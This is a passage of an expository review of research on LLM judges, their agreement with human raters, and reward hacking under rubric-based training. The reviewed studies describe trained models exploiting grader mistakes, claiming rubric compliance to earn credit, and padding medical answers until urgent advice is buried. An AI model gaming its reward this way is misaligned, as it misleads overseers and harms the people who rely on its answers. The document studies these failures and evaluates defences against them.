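If the models share a bias, replacing one with another shouldn't help much. Hardy and Kim tried to measure how much it could help, using generalisability theory, which divides the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. In a small invented example, two models score two lessons, and the table gives the squared error of each score.

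| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Lesson 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The overall average error is 5. Model A and lesson 1 each average 1 above that, and model B and lesson 2 each average 1 below. Based on these averages alone, model A's error on lesson 1 would be 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. It is actually 9, and the extra 2 is the interaction, the part of the error that depends on this particular combination of model and lesson. The same calculation gives an interaction of 2 or −2 in each of the other cells.

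Squaring these effects gives their contributions to the variance: 1 for the model, 1 for the lesson and 4 for the interaction. They sum to 6, the variance of the four errors. The model and the lesson therefore each account for 17% of the variance, and the interaction accounts for 67%.

Model B looks better on average, but switching from A to B would cut the error by 6 on lesson 1 and raise it by 2 on lesson 2. When most of the variation comes from the interaction between model and lesson, average results poorly predict which model will do better on the next lesson.

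With only one score in each cell, the interaction also includes chance, since model A might have had an error of 7 on lesson 1 if it had scored the lesson again. A full analysis treats the models and lessons as samples from larger groups and accounts for the differences between averages that interactions and chance alone can produce. In a table this small, it would find no clear evidence that either model was better.

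### Where the 15% comes from

The classroom analysis has four sources of variation: the model, the prompt, the rubric item and the transcript segment. For every combination, Hardy and Kim calculated a squared error,

e = (S − Y)²,

where S is the model's standardised score and Y is the teacher's value added, also on a standardised scale. Four sources can combine in 15 ways, counting each source alone. The table groups the resulting shares by whether a developer could act on them.

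| Part of the variation in squared error | Shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Involves neither model nor prompt | Item 0.08; transcript 0.02; item by transcript 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Involves model or prompt, but not the transcript | Model 0.07; prompt 0.02; model by prompt 0.02; model by item 0.03; prompt by item 0.01; all three 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Involves model or prompt, and depends on the transcript | Model by item by transcript 0.19; model by prompt by transcript 0.14; prompt by item by transcript 0.02 | 0.35 |
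| Remainder | Interaction of all four, mixed with chance | 0.24 |

(Each share is the median of a separate range of estimates, so they sum to 0.91 instead of 1.)

Hardy and Kim report that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15% of the misalignment error. They do not show the sum, but 15% matches the total of the model and prompt terms that involve at most two sources (0.07 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01). A developer could also use the 0.03 for model by prompt by item by picking the best combination of model and prompt for each item in advance, which would raise the figure to 18%. Still, 15% is a reasonable rough estimate of how much of this variation depends on choices that work the same way for every transcript.

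The models don't necessarily share the other 85%. All the terms that involve the model or the prompt sum to 0.53, excluding the remainder, which contains an interaction that involves both. Only 0.14 of the variation clearly involves neither. On these figures, most of the variation is specific to particular models and prompts, and a developer can't easily exploit it because it changes from one transcript to the next. This supports Hardy and Kim's warning that trying one model after another is unreliable, but not their suggestion that common pretraining accounts for much of the misalignment.

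They found more evidence of a shared pattern when they kept the sign of each error, so that rating a lesson too high differed from rating it too low. The item-by-transcript share rose from 0.04 to 0.12, which suggests that models often err in the same direction on the same material. They also report that factors involving the model or prompt could explain at most 56.4% of the signed error. That is close to the sum of those terms for the four main items, but it leaves out the remainder, another 17%. Some of that may also depend on the model and prompt, so the true ceiling could be as high as about 74%.

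A pattern that models share only weakly can still dominate their average. Hardy and Kim calculated that an average over 16 models and three prompts would measure the error they share on a given item and transcript with a reliability of 0.66. For one model with one prompt, the shares in the table imply a reliability of only about 0.08. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each model and leaves what they share, which helps if the shared part rises with learning and does harm if it falls as learning rises.

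However, Hardy and Kim grant that the error the models share includes some measurement error. If half a class had flu during test week, its measured value added would be too low, and every model that had rated its lessons highly would appear to be wrong in the same way.

The analysis also doesn't measure the total size of the error. Adding 100 to every number in the two-by-two table would leave all the shares unchanged, so a mistake of the same size by every model on every transcript would not appear in any share, even though it would be the clearest case of a common fault.

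The share for prompts is especially uncertain, with a median of 0.02 and a 95% interval from 0 to 0.58. Hardy and Kim take this to mean that prompts are brittle, so that changing the prompt can occasionally add a lot of error but doesn't bring consistent gains. A simpler explanation is that they tried only three prompts. When a variance is estimated from three values that follow a bell curve, the usual 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise warns that three wordings of a scoring instruction are too few to measure the effect of wording precisely. This experiment can't rule out that a much better prompt for scoring lessons exists.

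### Whether squared error measures misalignment

A low share for the model matters only if squared error is a good measure of misalignment. When S and Y both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error is

2 − 2r(S, Y).

The mean squared error between standardized scores is 2.3 when their correlation is −0.15, 2 when it is zero and 1.7 when it is 0.15, so error falls as alignment improves. But the decomposition concerns how individual errors differ, and with correlations this weak, those differences depend mainly on how extreme each score is.

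If the scores are unrelated to learning, a score s standard deviations from average has an expected squared error of s² + 1. That is 1 for an average score and 5 for a score two standard deviations above average. If scores and learning both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.15, the errors are about 1.0 and 3.9. At −0.15, they are about 1.0 and 6.3. Even with the positive correlation, a score far from average therefore has a large expected error.

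A cautious model could benefit from this. If it gave every lesson the average score, its average squared error would be 1, lower than the 1.7 of a model whose scores correlated with learning at 0.15, even though it couldn't tell lessons apart. Standardising each model's scores separately would remove that advantage, but a model's errors would still be larger on the lessons it scored unusually. The large share for model by item by transcript may simply mean that different models give unusual scores to different lessons.

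The signed errors can be used to check how much learning contributed, because all the scores for a transcript are compared with the same learning gain. If the gains varied as much as the scores, and the scores were unrelated to the gains and to one another, that shared gain would put about 44% of the variation in signed error into the transcript term. Hardy and Kim estimate that term at 3%, or 15% with the item-by-transcript term included. The most likely explanation is that their value-added figures varied much less than the models' scores. For the decomposition, they divided scores by two standard deviations, which gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.5. In their adjusted analysis, the unexplained part of value added had a standard deviation of 0.12.

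If so, Y was nearly constant by comparison, and the squared error was close to the squared distance of each score from the average. The shares would then mostly describe what leads models to give high or low scores, regardless of what the pupils learned. This does not affect the negative taus, which use only the order of the lessons.

The comparison with human experts has the same weakness. In a parallel analysis of the experts' squared error, Hardy and Kim found that the rubric item accounted for 33.8% of the variation and its interaction with the lesson for 25.2%, a total of 59%. For the models, the same two shares total 12%. Hardy and Kim argue that the experts' errors are concentrated where one would expect, because some aspects of teaching matter more for learning than others, while the models' errors are scattered and unstable. But items also differ in how often raters use the extremes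 of the scale, which would make squared error differ between items even if every item had the same relation with learning. The experts' analysis also has individual raters in place of models and prompts, and Hardy and Kim caution against comparing the absolute figures.

A developer could test more directly whether choosing a model helps. They could rank the 48 combinations of sixteen models and three prompts by their taus with learning for half of the teachers, then check whether the best ones still did well for the other half. If they did, choosing among models would help, even if the choice of model accounted for only a small share of the squared error. Hardy and Kim have published the models' outputs, so other researchers could try this on the same lessons, though the result might be unclear with so few independent outcomes.

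### Consistent judges and weak agreement with people

Some developers check a judge by running it again to see whether it gives the same scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalisability theory, explains that a model's particular reaction to a piece of work under a given prompt repeats from run to run. Agreement between runs therefore shows only that the model is consistent with that prompt. To find out whether another reasonable prompt would give the same ranking, a developer has to decide which prompts count as reasonable and then try some of them.

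A model judge can give almost the same scores every time and still disagree with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. The raters correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so noise in the human scores cannot explain the low correlations. Both models also scored the answers too high, by about 23 and 10 points. But they were much weaker than current leading models, and the answers came from a very weak model, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the judges that developers use now.

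Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues used stronger judges in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 analyse recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then rated how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the students. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

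That conclusion is too strong for these data, because the students' average is a poor standard. Most of their ratings were near the top of the scale, so there was little real variation for them to agree about, even though 87% were within a point of one another. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that average at √0.23, or 0.48. Correcting for this would raise the judges' correlations to roughly 0.33 to 0.69. The judges and students also ranked the three prompting methods in the same order.

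Other studies have found much closer agreement with people. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow the norms of research integrity, two judges agreed with the majority vote of three human annotators at 0.86 and 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance. The judges agreed with each other at 0.94. Across 13 healthcare studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges' correlations with experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low correlations came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts rated on several dimensions at once.

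How well judges match people seems to depend a lot on what they are rating. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between judges and people of 0.60 for how guarded a model's response was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. Agreement on lesson quality is probably closer to the lower figure. Good agreement on one rubric item doesn't guarantee good agreement on the next.

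Correlation with human scores also depends on the choice of test cases. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), LLM judges rated whether pairs of records matched, and their scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.92 overall. Among the true matches alone, the correlations were between 0.23 and 0.41 when the prompt revealed the correct label. People had given nearly all of those pairs high scores, which left little variation for a judge to predict. An evaluator who mixes obviously good lessons with obviously bad ones may likewise get a high correlation that is little evidence of how well the judge rates the ordinary lessons in between.

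A panel of judges can't replace the human check, because its members may share errors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) makes this point about its own panel of four judges. In that study, three people also rated a sample of 50 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. Such a sample can reveal a bias that the judges share, but not one that the human raters share too.

Closing the gap requires looking at outcomes. In the legal study, the students' ratings of the reasoning had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether GPT-5.4 had correctly predicted the court's decision. An AI judge that matched the students' ratings perfectly would have had the same correlation. The test was limited, however, because the court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have done about as well as the model.

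## What happens when a model is trained on the rubric

Scoring errors cause harm only when somebody acts on the scores. Suppose a language model scores teachers' lessons, and its scores correlate at −0.15 with what the pupils learned. It would put about 45% of pairs of teachers in the right order, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a school district that picked the highest scorers would tend to pick teachers whose pupils learn less than average. A developer who trained another model to earn high scores could do more harm, because training produces new kinds of work that nobody has compared with any outcome.

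### Choosing the highest scores

On a bell curve, the top 10% of cases average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If the district selects teachers by system score, and the relations between the measures follow straight lines, then

average Y of those selected = r(S, Y) × average S of those selected,

with every measure in standard deviations from its mean. The same rule holds for the expert scores, X.

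In the earlier example, the system's scores correlate at 0.65 with the expert scores and 0.117 with learning. The 100 selected teachers would average 0.65 × 1.755 = 1.14 standard deviations above the mean on the rubric, but 0.21 above it on learning. If the correlation with learning were −0.15, their pupils' learning would be 0.26 below the mean, but their rubric scores would still be 1.14 above it, so trained raters who checked the selected lessons would rate them just as highly.

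| Share selected | Average system score | Average expert score | Average outcome if r(S, Y) = 0.117 | Average outcome if r(S, Y) = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 1.14 | 0.21 | −0.26 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0.31 | −0.40 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.19 | 0.39 | −0.51 |

The correlations are the same in every row, but the gap between the rubric score and the outcome grows as the selection gets stricter. Developers apply similar selection pressure when they have a model write 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score. That score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

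### How rubric-based training works

Selection can only choose among lessons or answers that already exist. Reinforcement learning changes what a model produces, by making whatever earns a reward more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer and give the reward. Medical advice and lesson plans have no such check, so developers calculate the reward from a rubric:

1. A person or a language model writes a rubric for each prompt. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for things the answer should avoid.
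2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt, often 16.
3. A grader, usually another language model, marks each criterion 1 if it holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A formula combines the marks into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt, then adjusts the model so that it writes more answers like the better ones and fewer like the worse ones.

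The cycle repeats for hundreds of steps. If wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is the grader's mark, a common version of the reward is

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives a weight of 1 to each of three criteria: saying when to seek emergency care, mentioning fluids and mentioning rest. Recommending aspirin has a weight of −1, so an answer earns a point for not recommending it. An answer that explains only when to go to hospital scores (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. An answer that mentions fluids and rest but not the hospital scores (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Training would push the model towards the second answer, even though the first might save the baby's life.

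The correlation between the grader's scores and the goal determines which way training starts to move. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive an approximation for one small step:

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (A × expert score).

A is the grader's score for an answer minus the average score for that prompt, and η is the step size. The expert score rises if the grader and the expert tend to give high scores to the same answers. The same algebra applies to an outcome such as learning, so if the grader's scores correlated negatively with learning, training would reduce learning from the start.

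Only the correlation between the grader's and the expert's scores on answers to the same prompt matters here, not their shared tendency to score answers to easy questions higher. Ye and Benton found that this correlation fell during training, and that the expert's scores sometimes fell even while it was still positive. A correlation measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of how training will end.

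### When the grader misreads the rubric

A model can earn undeserved reward if the grader credits criteria the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits something that matters. To separate these causes, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions with rubrics written by language models. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which the paper considered weak, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the grades but was not used in training.

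Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly credited 10%. A developer might reasonably have accepted that. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers identified the criteria the grader had newly credited since the last check and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The grader's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine.

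Some of the initial 39% is probably due to chance. A grader that scores a borderline criterion inconsistently will sometimes credit it after rejecting it at the previous check, even if the answer has not improved. The increase to 65% is better evidence that the model was learning to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Under the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures may overstate the grader's errors, because the panel may sometimes have been wrong when the two disagreed. In a separate test against medical experts' marks, the strong grader did about as well as the individual panel members (80.2 against 79.7 to 80.9 on a measure that counts passes and fails equally).

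The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but of much the same kinds:

- In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as naming a treatment without the required warning.
- In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

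A model can also earn credit just by saying that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one small model first learned to copy answers that a stronger model had written with the rubric in view. After 600 steps of rubric-based training, 75.2% of the small model's answers to science questions contained phrases of the kind used to claim compliance with a rubric. One answer that got a perfect score stated that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. When the same grader rescored those answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

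Before the rubric-based training, a similar model had learned differently, with the stronger model guiding it word by word through answers it had written itself. Only 1.7% of its answers contained the suspect phrases, and regrading hardly changed its score. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related weakness in which graders give high marks for empty assurances and generic safety advice even if the required content is missing.

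### When the rubric leaves things out

A more accurate grader can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one trained under the strong grader, using the same three leading models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

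| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead. After training, the model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. They met more of the inclusion criteria but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding faults. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to make more claims of every sort, but not a higher proportion of false ones.

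The judges without a rubric were not neutral, however, because their instructions told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to mark down answers that list many items but get several wrong. They also rated conciseness separately. Different instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the original model, and a patient who wanted thorough information might have preferred the trained one. But the judges thought the trained model was less accurate as well as wordier, and a difference in accuracy is harder to attribute to taste.

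Overall quality fell less under a stronger grader. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

Having three leading models check every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble in the trained model itself. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that it might write next. The researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the model found those same answers with and without the rubric:

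Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

Δ is normally negative, because the model is less likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. If it gives a token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, that token contributes log(0.25) − log(0.5), or about −0.69. As the model learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it, Δ rises towards zero. When Δ stops rising or starts to fall, it may be time to stop training.

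In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores. Under the weak graders, both peaked around the middle of training, but the grader's scores did not reveal that the panel's scores had peaked. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is more persuasive than these correlations, because any two quantities that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly. Stopping at the peak of Δ brought a small practical gain. Across three model sizes, it left the panel score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for training to the peak of the grader's score.

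The signal also does not detect omissions from the rubric. Under the strong grader, Δ kept improving until the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Δ measures how far the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can improve even when the rubric is bad.

### When easy points make up for a serious mistake

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up points across criteria. In the fever example, two easy points more than made up for leaving out the hospital. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and tested it with HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Coverage, the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But appropriateness, the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell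 from 54.1 to 26.0. The agreed criteria include whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. In another answer, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call an ambulance.

The researchers had found the incentive for this before training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they reworded an answer. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalized it. Any developer could run a similar test on a rubric before training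 a model on it.

A further experiment tested whether adding up points for separate criteria was responsible for the low appropriateness score. It kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the reward combined them. In one version, the criteria were put into a few groups, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group. Appropriateness after training was 34.9, compared with 26.0 when points were added up criterion by criterion. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description with a condition that voids its points, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. Limiting the length of answers gave an appropriateness score of only 27.1, and tripling the weight of critical criteria, with some smaller adjustments, gave 25.3.

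Combining the criteria differently recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the points caused part of the loss. But every version remained far below the original model's 54.1. Some of the remaining loss may come from missing criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. The rubric doesn't penalize needless tests, for example.

Milder use of a rubric can help. The researchers also trained the model to imitate a published set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts. Coverage rose to 35.1 and appropriateness to 66.3. Choosing the best of six ordinary answers optimizes for the rubric much less than hundreds of rounds of training do. The quality of whichever models wrote the answers may also have contributed to the gains.

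### Changing how the reward treats the criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose randomly removing some of the criteria, typically 30% to 50%, at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The idea is that a trick that satisfies one criterion will earn nothing when that criterion is missing, while a generally good answer will still score well. Dropping criteria adds noise, especially when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion, but on average it does not change which answers training favours.

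The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked it every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In ordinary medical training, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. This rise and fall is what one would expect from Goodhart's law, and Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described it in 2023 for reward models, which learn to predict a score for an answer.

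Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. It made little difference to the peak scores, so it mainly slowed the decline. In both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better model than dropout did late in training. But finding that peak requires a stronger judge, and this one cost 20 times as much per token as the grader.

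Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together worked better. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because it concentrated training on criteria the model was already exploiting.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) breaks down the total score by sorting the criteria for general chat into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. As the total rose, the score for communication style stalled and the score for conciseness fell. Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominated the reward, so the model could raise its total without improving on the others.

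The proposed remedy compares the answers to a prompt on each dimension separately, puts the results on a common scale and averages them equally. The common scale is essential because if safety scores range from 0.9 to 1 and style scores from 0 to 1, a plain average ranks answers almost entirely by style. With plain averaging, the model scored 64.8 on a test of chat answers, compared with 67.4 with the ordinary rubric.

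They also tested dropout under the same conditions. The table gives average scores late in training, using whichever dropout rate did better on each test.

| Test | Ordinary rubric training | Dropout | Balanced dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

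Balancing did best in chat and science, where the rubrics weighted their dimensions most unevenly. In medicine, where the weights were already more equal, it was no better than dropout. The large advantage on GPQA Diamond is uncertain because the test has only 198 questions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the difference between two training methods on the same questions ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points across three pairs of runs.

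Balancing can't supply a quality the rubric omits, so Xia and colleagues added the score from a general model of people's preferences, after removing the part the rubric already explained. This raised the chat score to 79.6. The preference model alone reached 77.1, almost ten points above the ordinary rubric, so the rubric added fairly little on this test.

Another way to cover omissions is to penalise unnecessary or false sentences directly. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, measure coverage, the weighted share of criteria met, and precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two. With equal weights, it is

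2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

The combined reward gives 0.33 to an answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.2, and 0.6 to an answer with 0.6 on both. When answers were compared without a rubric, a model trained on coverage alone beat the original model on 10.6% of medical questions, and one trained on the combined reward beat it on 68.0%. This is the largest reversal among these repairs. But GPT-5.4 judged the answers with the same instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which emphasise accuracy and conciseness. The combined reward targets much the same qualities, so some improvement was to be expected.

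### Repairing the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes before a model exploits them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model tries to write a poor answer that meets every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, it might name Paris correctly but place it in Asia, which would get full marks if the rubric checks only the name. A separate judge confirms that the fault is serious, and another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer then loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

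On average, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, so the improvement came from better criteria. Models trained on them also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by less than a point.

This is a sensible precaution because a rubric repaired once can be used throughout training. But it can only fix faults that the attacking model finds and the judge detects. A lesson-plan rubric could survive every attack and still be unrelated to learning, because none of the models involved has information about which plans worked. The experiment also didn't track whether reward and quality diverged during training, so its evidence on reward hacking is indirect.

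### Updating the grader during training

A grader that works well on a model's early answers may fail on its later ones. Ye and Benton therefore train for a while, have an expert assess a small sample, and stop when the expert's scores start to fall. The expert then gives detailed written feedback on new answers, the researchers update the grader, and training resumes. Stopping in time matters because they found the damage hard to undo.

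The experiments used short stories by Qwen3-8B and research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the stories' ratings by 39 points, which was treated as the maximum possible gain. Training on an unimproved grader achieved 8% of that gain. Rewriting the grader's rubric using expert feedback achieved up to 35%, with about one-fiftieth as many expert assessments as direct training. For the research plans, rewriting the rubric was no better than leaving the grader's instructions unchanged.

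Fine-tuning the grader's parameters worked much better. For stories, it achieved about 80% of the full improvement with as few as one-twentieth of the assessments that direct training used, and the full improvement with a third. For research plans, it achieved the full improvement with a tenth. Written feedback mattered because a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores stopped being useful within 200 steps of each update.

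The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, and even the versions that used it sparingly required thousands of its assessments. Human experts would be slower and more expensive, and might disagree with one another more. Updating the grader also only helps keep its scores in line with the expert's, and doesn't fix a weak relationship between the expert's scores and the outcome, such as the one between CLASS scores and learning.

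### The reference is another judge

These experiments show that rubric scores can rise while another judge rates the answers lower. None measured whether patients recovered or pupils learned. Even where physicians wrote the criteria, a language model decided whether the answers met them.

The main judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure of accuracy). The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57), which is a concern when training makes answers four times as long.

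The choice of judge can also reverse the result. When two judges in that study compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the original model in 1.2% of clear decisions and the other in 90.3%. Both preferred the original model in medicine and the trained model in writing and dialogue, so training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse.

Tests with fixed answers don't depend on a judge's taste. After ordinary rubric training, the same small model scored 2.6 points lower on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 3.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond. These changes are small compared with the 28-point fall in appropriateness, which suggests that the model kept most of its knowledge but used it badly in open-ended answers. Exam scores don't measure whether the longer answers harmed anyone. A parent who received 11,000 characters about a baby's fever might find the emergency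 advice or give up before reaching it, and these studies didn't track what parents did.

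## Measuring outcomes directly in medicine, research and software

Two studies of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics followed the patients, unlike the work on rubric-trained medical models. Doctors rated the care from the written notes, and callers later asked the patients by phone how they were. In both studies the ratings were better with the tool, but neither found a clear change in how the patients fared.

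### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit, but the clinician makes every decision. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

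In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The table covers the main study period, which followed a month for clinicians to get used to the tool.

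| Part of the visit | Relative fall in errors | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

The last column can be used to calculate how common errors were. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits is a fall of 7.2 percentage points. Since this was a 12.7% relative fall, the physicians found a meaningful treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% of visits with it.

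Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those who were treated without the tool, 4.3% said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Even so, 4% is far below 57%, so most of the errors the physicians counted did not stop the patient from feeling better within about a week.

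Some of the improvement may also be in the notes rather than the care. A clinician who asks about allergies but does not write down the answer looks careless to someone reading the record. The tool encourages fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Errors fell most in history-taking, where fuller notes would help most. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29.

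Korom and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. The models' agreement with the physicians on whether the history contained an error (kappas of 0.28 and 0.31) was slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another (0.26). Both models therefore passed the usual test for replacing a physician rater. But their estimates of the fall in treatment errors, 21.5% and 19.1%, were at least one and a half times the physicians' estimate of 12.7%. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, since clinicians with the tool had spent weeks writing notes that a language model would check.

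Patients' behavior after a visit is also an imperfect measure. Patients who received a medicine that the physicians thought inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Presumably some of them wanted the medicine and were content to get it. If so, a tool that reduces needless antibiotic prescriptions could improve care even as more patients go to other clinics.

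### The randomised trial

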